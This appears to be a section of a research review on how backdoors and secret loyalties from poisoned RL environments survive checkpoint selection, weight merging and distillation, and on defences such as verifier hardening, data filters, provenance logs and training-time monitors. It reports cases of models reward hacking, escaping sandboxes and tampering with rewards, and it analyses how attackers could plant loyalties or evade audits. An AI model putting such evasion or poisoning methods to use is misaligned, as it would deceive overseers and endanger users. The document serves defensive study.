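Many developers keep the last checkpoint. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, compared this rule with choosing the checkpoint that had the highest reward on either recent training tasks or held-out tasks. They trained three models of at most about a billion parameters with GRPO, and none of the three rules was consistently best. For one model, the checkpoints chosen by held-out reward averaged 52.5% on a mathematics contest, against 47.5% for the last checkpoint, but the standard deviation across three runs was 13.9 points. They also warn that a rising training reward can be a sign of reward hacking.

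Keeping the last checkpoint is hard to beat in supervised fine-tuning too. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run. But choosing by accuracy on about 300 held-out mathematics problems gained only 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to +0.35. A developer who follows either rule will often release a late checkpoint, which has been trained in every environment in the stage.

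Developers also choose a checkpoint between stages. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports choosing the SFT checkpoint for RL partly by pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, because a checkpoint with better single-attempt accuracy later collapsed during RL. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, also describes looking for the SFT checkpoint with the most potential. A checkpoint that produces more varied solutions may also produce more unwanted ones, though neither paper examines this.

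A rare behaviour barely changes ordinary benchmark scores. If it appears on 1 in 10,000 questions and ruins the answer each time, the score falls by 0.01 points, far less than the usual gap between checkpoints. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with cleanly fine-tuned ones and found differences mostly near zero on three of four general benchmarks. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, the differences ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points, so a crude backdoor can change a score noticeably, but the change may look like an improvement.

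Choosing a checkpoint by its score can favour the affected one, because a poisoned environment may still teach a useful skill. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoored agent got better at its tasks during clean RL and kept its backdoor, so a developer comparing scores would have picked the later checkpoint. If a poisoned environment adds one point of real ability, and the benchmark measures each checkpoint with an independent standard error of one point, the checkpoint after the environment scores higher than the one before it 76% of the time. With two points of real ability, this rises to 92%.

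A tampered verifier can do more damage if the developer also uses it to choose which checkpoint to release. *PragReST* (2026) picks its GRPO checkpoint with the same judge that supplied the training reward, applied to new questions. The new questions guard against memorised answers but not against a bad judge. For example, one checkpoint might write sound patches on 50% of coding tasks and careless ones on 2%, while a later one writes sound patches on 40% and careless ones on 20%. A test suite that accepts both kinds would score them at 52% and 60%, so the developer would release the later checkpoint, which is worse.

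Safety scores can mislead in the same way. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models gave fewer harmful answers to ordinary requests after a training stage that also gave them a backdoor. A developer choosing between versions by refusal rate would have picked the backdoored one.

### How large a test would have to be

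If each of $n$ independent test inputs has probability $q$ of showing a behaviour, the chance that the test shows it at least once is $1 - (1-q)^n$, the same formula as for the behaviour appearing in a group of attempts. With $q = 1/10{,}000$ and 1,000 inputs, the chance is 9.5%. The table shows how it rises with more inputs, or with inputs more likely to provoke the behaviour.

| Share of inputs that show the behaviour | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 30,000 inputs |
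|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each input has probability $q$ of provoking the behaviour, a tester needs about $3/q$ inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Making each input ten times as likely to provoke the behaviour helps about as much as running ten times as many inputs, and usually takes less effort if the tester has some idea what to look for.

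The grader also has to recognise the behaviour. If it misses half the cases, the 9.5% chance of detection falls to 4.9%. Running the same tasks on more checkpoints doesn't help much. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) ran the same 76 tasks on 16 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Think, which is a good way to compare checkpoints, but if none of the tasks contains a trigger, none of the 1,216 answers will show the backdoor. If a behaviour appears on 1 in 10,000 inputs, there is a 0.8% chance that any of the 76 tasks would trigger it.

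The rate may also be far lower than 1 in 10,000. If the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary users never type, the behaviour will be so rare on ordinary inputs that the tester can't run enough of them to find it. The tester then needs inputs designed to provoke the behaviour.

Hughes and colleagues show that backdoor triggers are hard to find, even for a tester who knows the attacker's aim and has the model's weights. They attached thousands of candidate words to harmful requests. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other words, so the test revealed that something was wrong with the model but didn't identify the trigger. Two methods that optimise the prompt never recovered the trigger, while one that also used second derivatives recovered it 42% of the time. According to the abstract of their benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques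 can flag poisoned models but none reliably surfaces the backdoor. A flag may be all a developer needs to choose between checkpoints. If the later one reacts strangely to many inputs and the earlier one doesn't, that is enough reason to hold back the later one.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned data, and introduces a scanner that extracts some of this data to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner may work less well on backdoors from an RL environment, because GRPO trains the model on its own responses and not on the wording of the prompts.

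### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer that suspects an environment can go back to a checkpoint saved before the environment was used and retrain without it. This removes everything the model learned from that environment, even if no one knows the backdoor's trigger. It works better than searching later checkpoints for one with a low attack success rate (ASR), because a backdoor that disappears can return. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, ASR fluctuated during SFT.

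A checkpoint is safe if it was saved before the first update that used the environment. When 200 poisoned tasks are shuffled randomly through a stage, the first comes up on average 0.5% (1/201) of the way through, so the developer has to repeat nearly the whole stage. If the developer had used the environment only in the last tenth of the stage, most of the stage would be safe to keep.

A developer who goes back to an earlier checkpoint has to repeat the later training and test the model again, which causes delay. The Allen Institute's extended RL run for its 32B model used about 73 GPU-hours per step. Going back from step 2,300 to step 1,000 and retraining at the same rate would take about 95,000 GPU-hours and nearly 18 days. Gaps between saved checkpoints increase the amount of training to repeat. The intermediate RL checkpoints in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* include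 steps 800 and 1,050 but none between them. If no others had been saved, a developer who had introduced a bad environment at step 1,040 would have to go back to step 800 and also repeat the 240 good steps before the environment was introduced.

To tell which checkpoints a poisoned environment could have affected, the developer needs records of when it used each environment. A list of purchases isn't enough, because a supplier may have delivered several versions, or the developer may have used its tasks to generate SFT examples months earlier. The developer also needs records of which models started from which checkpoints and which served as teachers. Without these records, the only safe choice is a checkpoint from before the supplier's first delivery, and for a long-standing supplier that could mean redoing all of post-training.

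### Averaging the weights of several models

Some developers release an average of several models. If $N$ models all started from weights $\theta_0$, the plain average is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_i - \theta_0),$$

so whatever one model learned enters the result at $1/N$ of its original strength. If only one of the models contains a backdoor, merging should dilute it.

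*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) measured this with a backdoor that its designers intended for merged models.

| Number of models averaged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 91.7% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

The backdoor kept most of its strength at a third of its original weight but lost most of it at a quarter, so the effect has a threshold. All the figures are multiples of 1/24, which suggests the test used only 24 prompts. If so, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

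The threshold may differ for other backdoors. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies language models trained to grade answers, reports that merging two models at equal weight worked as a defence even though both had been poisoned. Presumably each model diluted the other's backdoor, which wouldn't happen if one supplier had planted the same backdoor in both. *Lethe* (2025) deliberately dilutes backdoors by merging a suspect model with one fine-tuned on a little clean data.

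In other experiments, merging spread the backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tested two attacks, each followed by merging models trained for different tasks. On tasks the attacker hadn't targeted, the average attack success rate rose from 55.6% in the individual models to 69.6% in the merged model with one attack, and from 40.0% to 59.0% with the other.

Dilution also conflicts with the purpose of merging, which is to keep what each model learned. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that merging expert models kept 99.0% of their gains at 8 billion parameters and 87.3% at 1.7 billion. The developer still has to test candidate merges, and will naturally pick one that preserves the experts' skills. Such a merge is unlikely to always lose a behaviour implanted during the same training.

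Developers also average successive checkpoints from one run. In pretraining, NVIDIA chose such an average as the base model for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), whereas *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 averages with a single checkpoint and kept the single checkpoint. In post-training, averaging would dilute the effect of a poisoned environment only if some of the checkpoints were saved before the model trained on it.

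None of these merging results appears to concern a behaviour that a model learned through RL.

### Distillation from a teacher

Other developers besides DeepSeek also finish with on-policy distillation, which trains the student model on text it writes itself. *Motif 3* (2026) describes combining seven specialists this way, six of them trained with GRPO. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for safety and conversation.

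In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used SFT to plant a backdoor in a teacher and then distilled the teacher into clean students. The students never saw a harmful example answer. When about 50 of the roughly 10,000 prompts (0.5%) contained the trigger, the attack success rate in the students was between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the pair of models. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, it reached 89.2% in one pair. Three older forms of distillation, which train on fixed text from the teacher, gave 53% to 62% for the same pair.

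Backdoors passed to the students even when Fu and colleagues discarded every harmful answer that a student wrote. RL with a verifier could not have done this, because it reinforces only what the model tries. To see why distillation differs, suppose a student begins its answer to a triggered request either by refusing or by complying, and complies with probability $p$, while the teacher complies with probability $q$. For this one choice, distillation raises the student's log-odds of complying at a rate proportional to

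$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for RL, with the difference in log-odds in place of the difference in reward. If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 95%, the difference in log-odds is about 7.5, whereas the difference in reward is at most 1 when a verifier gives rewards of 0 or 1. If the developer compares the full probability distributions, as Fu and colleagues did, every triggered prompt pushes the student towards complying, even when the student refuses. The push is still weak when $p$ is very small.

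Luo and colleagues provide the main evidence on a behaviour implanted by RL. They planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 teachers with a variant of GRPO, then distilled the teachers into clean students using 1,000 clean prompts and a small number of triggered ones. When teacher and student were the same size, 30 triggered prompts gave an attack success rate (ASR) of about 67% at 3 billion parameters and 50% at 7 billion. A smaller student needed more triggered prompts to acquire the backdoor. When a 3-billion-parameter teacher was distilled into a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the ASR stayed near zero with 30 triggered prompts and reached about 98% with 100.

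With more training, fewer triggered prompts were enough to implant the backdoor. With only 10 such prompts, the 3-billion-parameter student had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero after 8 passes through the data and about 67% after 16. A developer who tested it after 8 passes would have found almost no sign of the backdoor, even with the right trigger. The student learned the backdoor faster when training compared the probabilities of several likely tokens at each step instead of only the token the student had written. Motif 3 uses the single-token version. Limiting the size of each update delayed the backdoor but did not reliably prevent it.

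In all these experiments, the distillation prompts contained the trigger. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Luo and colleagues' result therefore isn't evidence that a backdoor passes to a student under clean supervision. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) used comparison students to separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of the poisoned prompts. In Llama and Gemma models, the prompts accounted for nearly all of the student's backdoor, while in a smaller Qwen student the teacher was essential.

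Real pipelines might include such triggered prompts by accident. Motif 3's developers switch off the environments' grading during distillation, which suggests that the student works on tasks from the same kinds of environment as its teachers. If those tasks include the poisoned ones, the environment both backdoors the teacher and supplies the triggered prompts. The 200 or so poisoned tasks in Guo and colleagues' attack would provide about as many triggered prompts as Fu and colleagues used in their 2% condition.

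When the trigger is missing from the data, the form of distillation seems to matter most. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger, which worked 99% and 100% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on general instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, although the trigger in that test had been adapted to the distillation data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) also found that existing backdoors don't reliably survive distillation, but that an attacker who plans for distillation can build one that does. Other models wrote OLMo 3's SFT examples, so training on them is the form of distillation that passed on the backdoor least often.

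A developer can also filter the teacher's signal. Fu and colleagues replaced rare words in each prompt and compared the teacher's probabilities for the original and reworded versions. Where the two differed too much, they used the probabilities for the reworded prompt. This cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%, while clean fine-tuning left it at 55.0%. The method depends on the trigger being a rare word, and stricter settings reduce the student's ability somewhat.

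Teachers also complicate rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA used an earlier checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Ultra as one of that model's teachers. A developer who rolls back a student but keeps a teacher that trained in the suspect environment could reintroduce the behaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a teacher model's trait by training on text unrelated to that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the original 2025 experiments, in which a teacher instructed to love cats wrote lists of numbers, and students trained on those lists sometimes came to prefer cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits as well.

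Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). This is usually the case when a developer distils its own specialist models. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, as its title indicates, attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk is lower in pipelines that train all the weights.

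Mansurov and colleagues tested whether number lists from a teacher model could pass on a backdoor or a broader property, knowledge gained from training on a benchmark. The backdoor didn't pass to students trained on the lists, which refused at most 2% of triggered requests. The knowledge did pass to a small student, which scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, when its teacher had trained on the benchmark's training questions, and 47.4% when the teacher hadn't. On GPQA Diamond, a harder test, the corresponding difference was 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198.

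Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how often each property affects the teacher's output. A broad property slightly changes the output probabilities almost everywhere, including in lists of numbers, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. The German-speaking model of Clarke and colleagues complicates this explanation, because its broad trait became a backdoor in the student once clean lists were mixed in.

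The teachers in these experiments got their traits from instructions or from fine-tuning on examples. Nobody seems to have tested a trait learned in an RL environment. If the explanation holds for RL, a general habit of writing careless code would be more likely than a backdoor to pass to the student this way, and removing the careless code from the teacher's answers might not prevent that.

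## Who controls placement, amount, order and release

The developer's staff normally decide which training stage uses an environment, how often its tasks come up and which checkpoint to release. They make these choices mostly through a training configuration, the files that list which environments a run uses, in what proportions and when. The supplier of a poisoned environment normally doesn't control these choices, but an insider who can edit those files may be able to pick the position that best suits an attack.

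### Four kinds of attacker

A dishonest supplier of environments controls the prompts, the files, the reference solutions and usually the first version of the verifier. It can learn how pipelines generally work from the OLMo 3 and Composer 2 technical reports, among others. It can also infer a little from orders, since a request for harder tasks suggests that the buyer's models have improved. It can test the model after release like any other user, but by then the run is over. It cannot control whether its tasks are used in RL or become SFT examples, how many times the model sees them, what training follows or which checkpoint the developer picks.

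Selling to many labs partly makes up for a supplier's limited control. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a planted behaviour reaches a released model only if five conditions are met, each independently with a probability of 70%. The attack then succeeds 17% of the time. An insider who can guarantee three of the conditions succeeds 49% of the time. A supplier that can guarantee none of them but sells the same environment to five labs reaches at least one lab's released model about 60% of the time, if the labs' outcomes are independent. In practice, labs' pipelines are too alike for that. Still, a supplier that doesn't care which model it affects may not need much control.

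The attacker may instead be an intruder or a contractor at an honest supplier. A contractor who writes rubrics may control only a few dozen tasks. An intruder in the delivery system could alter any environment, including one the developer has already approved, if the developer fetches updates automatically. The intruder can also read the supplier's correspondence with its customers. Whatever a dishonest supplier can't control, these attackers can't control either, and the honest supplier's staff may also notice or overwrite their changes. Checking the supplier's ownership and reputation doesn't help, because the company is honest.

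An insider's control depends on their job. Someone who maintains an environment may have no say in its weight, and the person running the RL stage may not control the release. Insiders can usually learn far more than outsiders, including the schedule, the later stages and the tests the model will face. They can't guarantee that the model will ever try the unwanted behaviour during training, or that colleagues won't change the rewards halfway through, as Cursor's staff did.

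An accident at Anthropic suggests that a configuration change could go unnoticed for some time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations in the software behind the company's environments caused a fraction of training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning, which the company works hard to avoid. If such mistakes can get into production runs, a deliberate change that looks like a mistake probably can too.

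The fourth attacker is an AI system that writes environments. It can set the contents and verifiers of thousands of tasks, more than any person is likely to read. A model that is asked for one coding task at a time has less information about the pipeline than a supplier does. An agent that works inside the developer's code repository may be able to read and even edit the training configuration, which would make it an insider. Without that access, the system can't control the things a supplier can't control, or whether other copies of it will write tasks with the same flaw. The system needn't have bad intentions of its own. A model with an implanted loyalty could write environments that pass the loyalty on to its successor, although nobody seems to have tested this with RL environments.

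### Six choices and who makes them

Companies divide these decisions differently and seldom publish the details, so the second column of the table gives a typical arrangement.

| Choice | Who usually decides | What the choice changes | Record or check that would expose a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an environment | The team that buys or builds environments, with reviewers | Whether the poison enters at all | A fingerprint (hash) of the approved version, compared with the version each run loaded |
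| Mixing weight | The team that runs the RL stage | The poison's share of the reward signal | Each supplier's share of the signal, compared with the approved weight |
| Schedule | The RL team, or an adaptive sampler | How much training follows the last poisoned update | A log of when each task came up and why the sampler chose it |
| Verifier code | The supplier at first, then the developer's engineers | Which attempts earn reward | A second verifier from another source, run on a sample of attempts |
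| Final stage | The leaders of post-training | Whether later training can penalise the behaviour | The approved list of data for that stage, and tests before and after it |
| Checkpoint | Senior staff, on advice from those who test the model | Whether the released weights include the poisoned updates | A family tree of checkpoints and teacher models, and tests on the exact weights released |

Release has the clearest published chain of responsibility. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs before deployment, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Mixing weights may change many times during the research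 phase, so reviewers at the end of that phase would have to reconstruct the changes from records.

If an adaptive sampler sets the schedule, no person chooses when a given task comes up, but the supplier gains some indirect influence over the timing through the difficulty of its tasks.

### Reviewing environments before they enter training

Anthropic has published the most detailed account by any developer of how it reviews its own environments. The company started with a few classifiers and gradually expanded to automated review of every environment before and during training runs, with people deciding the flagged cases. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than this system could vet them.

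In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software so that every reward and environment must follow an agreed specification, and it required each repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from rewards a model could cheat to tasks that didn't work. Most of these had presumably passed the earlier review.

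To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew a model could cheat. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's released models misbehaved as much. Because the run concentrated known faults, it is weak evidence about a normal mix in which a tenth of the environments are flawed and many of those are merely broken. But it suggests that accepting a bad environment can affect much more than the skill it is meant to teach.

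After the July incidents in third-party test environments, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to monitor those environments for attempts to probe or escape them. Most RL has since resumed, but some environments remain paused until staff can review them by hand or a newer classifier is ready.

The review was weak partly because human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The review also looks for cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so it could well approve poisoned tasks like those of Guo and colleagues, which rewarded real solutions.

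### Isolating and hardening the verifier

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first measured how often a model can cheat existing verifiers. They told three frontier models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 terminal tasks, without showing them the verifiers' code. The models found at least one way to cheat in 409 tasks, or 22%.

The defence has two steps. The first isolates the verifier. The agent works in one sandbox, and the system copies only specified outputs into a second sandbox, where the agent can't reach the verifier. The second step is a loop of attack and repair. A fairly weak model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer model proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if known honest solutions still pass, a fresh solver can still complete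 the task, and a review finds that the repair hasn't weakened any checks.

Zeng and colleagues then tested the result with stronger models. The table shows the share of all Claude Opus 5's attempts in which it cheated successfully.

| Tasks | What the attacker knew | Original verifier | After isolation | After isolation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks) | The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
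| Terminal Bench | Publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Terminal Bench | The verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | The task only | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| KernelBench | The verifier's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | The task only | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA | The verifier's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

Isolation alone greatly reduced cheating by attackers who hadn't seen the code, but had almost no effect on those who had. Repair helped against both, with diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, the first two rounds cut the cheating rate for attackers who knew the code from 96.1% to 76.8%, and the other thirteen cut it to 63.1%. Honest performance fell only slightly, with Opus 5 solving 93.1% of attempts before hardening and 91.2% after. When Zeng and colleagues removed the three acceptance checks, the cheating rate fell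 further, but honest performance dropped to 71.2%. A developer who hardens verifiers without such checks may penalise good work.

A model in training doesn't normally see the verifier's code, so the "task only" rows are the best guide to accidental reward hacking, and their results are encouraging. They are a poor guide to sabotage, because Zeng and colleagues assume that whoever wrote the environment was honest. The loop uses the supplied reference solution as an example of correct work. It might still catch a sabotaged test suite that accepts broken patches, since the attacking model searches for that sort of gap. But there is no reason to expect it to flag a task that rewards real solutions that also contain something unwanted.

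Nobody has yet trained a model on the hardened environments, so their effect on what a model learns from RL is unknown. Hardening also gives an AI system permission to rewrite verifiers, which is one of the powers the fourth attacker needs. A developer who uses the loop should keep a history of every repair and have somebody check a sample of the repairs without relying on the model that made them.

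### Filtering the data

Another defence is to screen the dataset for suspicious items before training starts. In *Insider Training*, a preprint from the research programme LASR Labs, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested several such filters against an internal attacker, who could be an employee or a misaligned AI system. The attacker could edit the data or the reward and knew which defences the developer used.

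The training had the legitimate purpose of making a 12-billion-parameter model answer more briefly, but it also had a hidden aim of making the model fond of either turkeys or the United Kingdom. In the SFT version, another copy of the model, instructed to feel affection for the target, wrote 10,000 short answers, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the target openly. In the RL version, one grader rewarded brevity and another secretly rewarded praise of the target. The attacker also replaced a quarter or half of the 500 prompts with ones that invited the model to talk about the target. Before training, the model chose the target in about 20% of comparisons with alternatives. Both versions raised that share to over 40%.

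The language-model judge in the table first looked for odd themes in the whole dataset and then checked each item against them. The other two filters compared the data with a clean reference set, one by word frequency and the other by meaning. The baseline removed 10% of items at random. The figures show the share of poisoned items each filter caught.

| Filter | SFT, turkeys | SFT, UK | RL, turkeys | RL, UK (new prompts) | RL, UK (existing prompts) |
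|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Language-model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% | 7% | 23% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% | 11% | 6% |
| Similarity of meaning | 16% | 7% | 68% | 6% | 11% |

In the RL tests, the three real filters wrongly removed at most 3% of the clean prompts, except that the judge removed 16% in the last column. Only the prompts about turkeys stood out clearly. The United Kingdom comes up often in ordinary data, and the filters mostly failed to separate the planted prompts from the rest. Against SFT data with no open mention of the target, they did about as well as chance.

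A filter's usefulness also depends on how rare the poison is. Suppose 200 tasks in a set of 10,000 are poisoned, about the proportion in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A filter that catches 68% of the poisoned tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag 136 poisoned tasks and 98 clean ones, and miss the other 64 poisoned tasks. The 136 correct flags would be enough to alert somebody. If the filter caught only 11% of the poisoned tasks, it would flag 22 of them and the same 98 clean ones. About four in five flagged tasks would then be clean, and a reviewer might start dismissing flags, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

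Unusual but clean data make this worse. Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on a clean set of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. They had set the word-frequency filter to wrongly flag 10% of clean items, but it flagged 77.6% of this set.

The filters had no access to the secret grader. They could reduce its effect only by removing prompts that gave it something to reward, and on the UK prompts they reduced the effect no more clearly than random removal did. The attacks weren't especially stealthy, since they lowered the model's score on a general knowledge benchmark by 10 to 15 points, which many developers would notice, and used far more poison than the roughly 2% in Guo and colleagues' training sets. An outside supplier probably knows less about a developer's filters than this attacker did, so filters might work better against a supplier's attack,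 but the study didn't test that.

### Recording and approving the configuration

Filters and hardened verifiers check an environment's contents, but they don't show whether somebody has tripled its weight or moved it to the end of the run. To detect those changes, the developer needs provenance records that list, for each update to the model, the environments used, their versions, suppliers and weights, and the version of each verifier.

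Suppose a developer approves the leap-year coding environment at 2% of the mix for the first 600 steps of a 1,000-step stage. If the record shows 2% until step 900 and 9% after that, the environment was used for longer and at a higher share than approved, even though every task in it is unchanged and passes review.

An insider who can change the configuration may also be able to change the log. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping tamper-proof transcripts of its agents, for example in storage that accepts new entries but no edits. The same kind of storage would suit configurations. A record still shows only where an item came from and when the run used it. If somebody has compromised a trusted supplier, the record will look normal until the developer learns of it.

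Under second-person approval, no one can change a training configuration alone. A malicious insider has to deceive or recruit a colleague, and the record includes a second name. There seems to be no published experiment on how often approvers catch harmful configurations, so the case for the practice rests on common sense and its long use in other areas of security. The dismissed flags at Anthropic are a reason not to expect too much of it. Approvers who see dozens of routine changes a day will probably approve most of them with little scrutiny, so it may be better to require approval only for the most important changes, such as a large rise in one supplier's weight or a new environment in the last tenth of a run. With an adaptive sampler, the approver can approve only the sampler's rules and its limits on each supplier in advance, not the schedule itself.

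Requiring a second person's approval does not protect against an outside supplier whose poisoned environment has an ordinary weight and place in the schedule. It can also fail if the requester is the approver's boss.

Developers can also reduce the number of people who could act as insiders. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights, and it runs an automated review of changes to infrastructure code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes reducing permanent privileges in its research systems. Both companies made these changes mainly to prevent theft, hacking and escape, but they should also make it harder to tamper with a training run.

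### Safety cases and monitoring during training

In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

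According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines include having both AI agents and people check training datasets, and tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their environments. OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it, and using checkpoints from current runs to attack its own sandboxes. The guidelines cover RL but not deployment. If a poisoned environment produces SFT examples, the developer would need to apply the same checks to SFT.

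Requiring a document before a run continues fits the problem of placement well, because the document could include the six choices. It would give each supplier's expected share of the reward signal, the planned order and what training follows. But most of the guidelines the newspaper describes concern reward hacking and escape, and a run could meet them even with a poisoned environment in its last hundred steps.

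OpenAI already requires monitoring for all RL that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

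This monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It could catch a poisoned task that rewards leaking credentials while the model is still learning to leak them, which is earlier than any test of the finished model could. It would probably miss a poisoned task that rewards a subtle flaw in otherwise good code, because no single attempt would look like a violation.

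### Testing the finished model

Each stage can pass its own tests even when the stages together poison the model, so a developer also has to test the model that comes out of the whole pipeline. These tests cover the combined effect of every supplier, stage and insider, and the tester doesn't need to know who did what.

In a later assessment of the summer 2026 incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. The company has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise with no legitimate solution. Nobody had planted the behaviour or tied it to a secret trigger, yet the audit underestimated it, and a backdoor would be harder to find.

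OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as before release. Repeating the same tests during training helps trace poison, because a change between two checkpoints narrows down which environments could have caused it. This works only if the tests provoke the poisoned behaviour. Developers also have to protect the tests. Researchers have shown that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples can put a backdoor into a safety classifier, with so little effect on its general robustness that testers might not notice. A clean result is weaker evidence if the same supplier or AI system contributes to both the environments and the monitors.

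### Where writers on secret loyalties disagree

Writers who worry about secret loyalties agree on most of the defences but disagree about what to do first. They want developers to secure the training pipeline, audit the models and keep better records.

Some think the main shortage is of engineering effort. They argue that tamper-proof logs, approval by several people and strict control over model weights need little new research, and that companies mostly have to accept the expense and slower work. In their view, data filtering and model auditing still need new methods. Others put more weight on research because they doubt that companies will have such security in place when it matters. One rough proposal divides new research according to the safeguards developers will have. It gives about 55% of the effort to methods for a developer that audits its models and prevents anyone from swapping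 the deployed one, but doesn't track its training data. Another 40% goes to methods for a developer that also tracks the data, and 5% to methods for one that only audits. According to the proposal, leading companies are probably in this last group today, but the group gets little of the effort because research on models can't stop someone from swapping the weights file.

They also disagree about timing. One side argues that an attacker would gain little from a loyal model today and would do better to wait until a model can plant the same loyalty in its successors, which would leave time to develop defences. The other argues that even a narrow loyalty could be useful now, because models already work on classified military networks and write a good deal of production code. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness for the most sophisticated kind of loyalty. Their view is compatible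 with either argument, because a narrow loyalty doesn't need that awareness.

These writers also disagree about backdoors that only remove a model's safety training. Some do not count them as secret loyalties. Others consider them less dangerous than a true loyalty but possibly harder to defend against, and would start red-team exercises with them because they are the easiest to plant. Guo and colleagues' experiments support starting there, because general compliance with harmful requests is the behaviour they showed poisoned RL tasks can teach.

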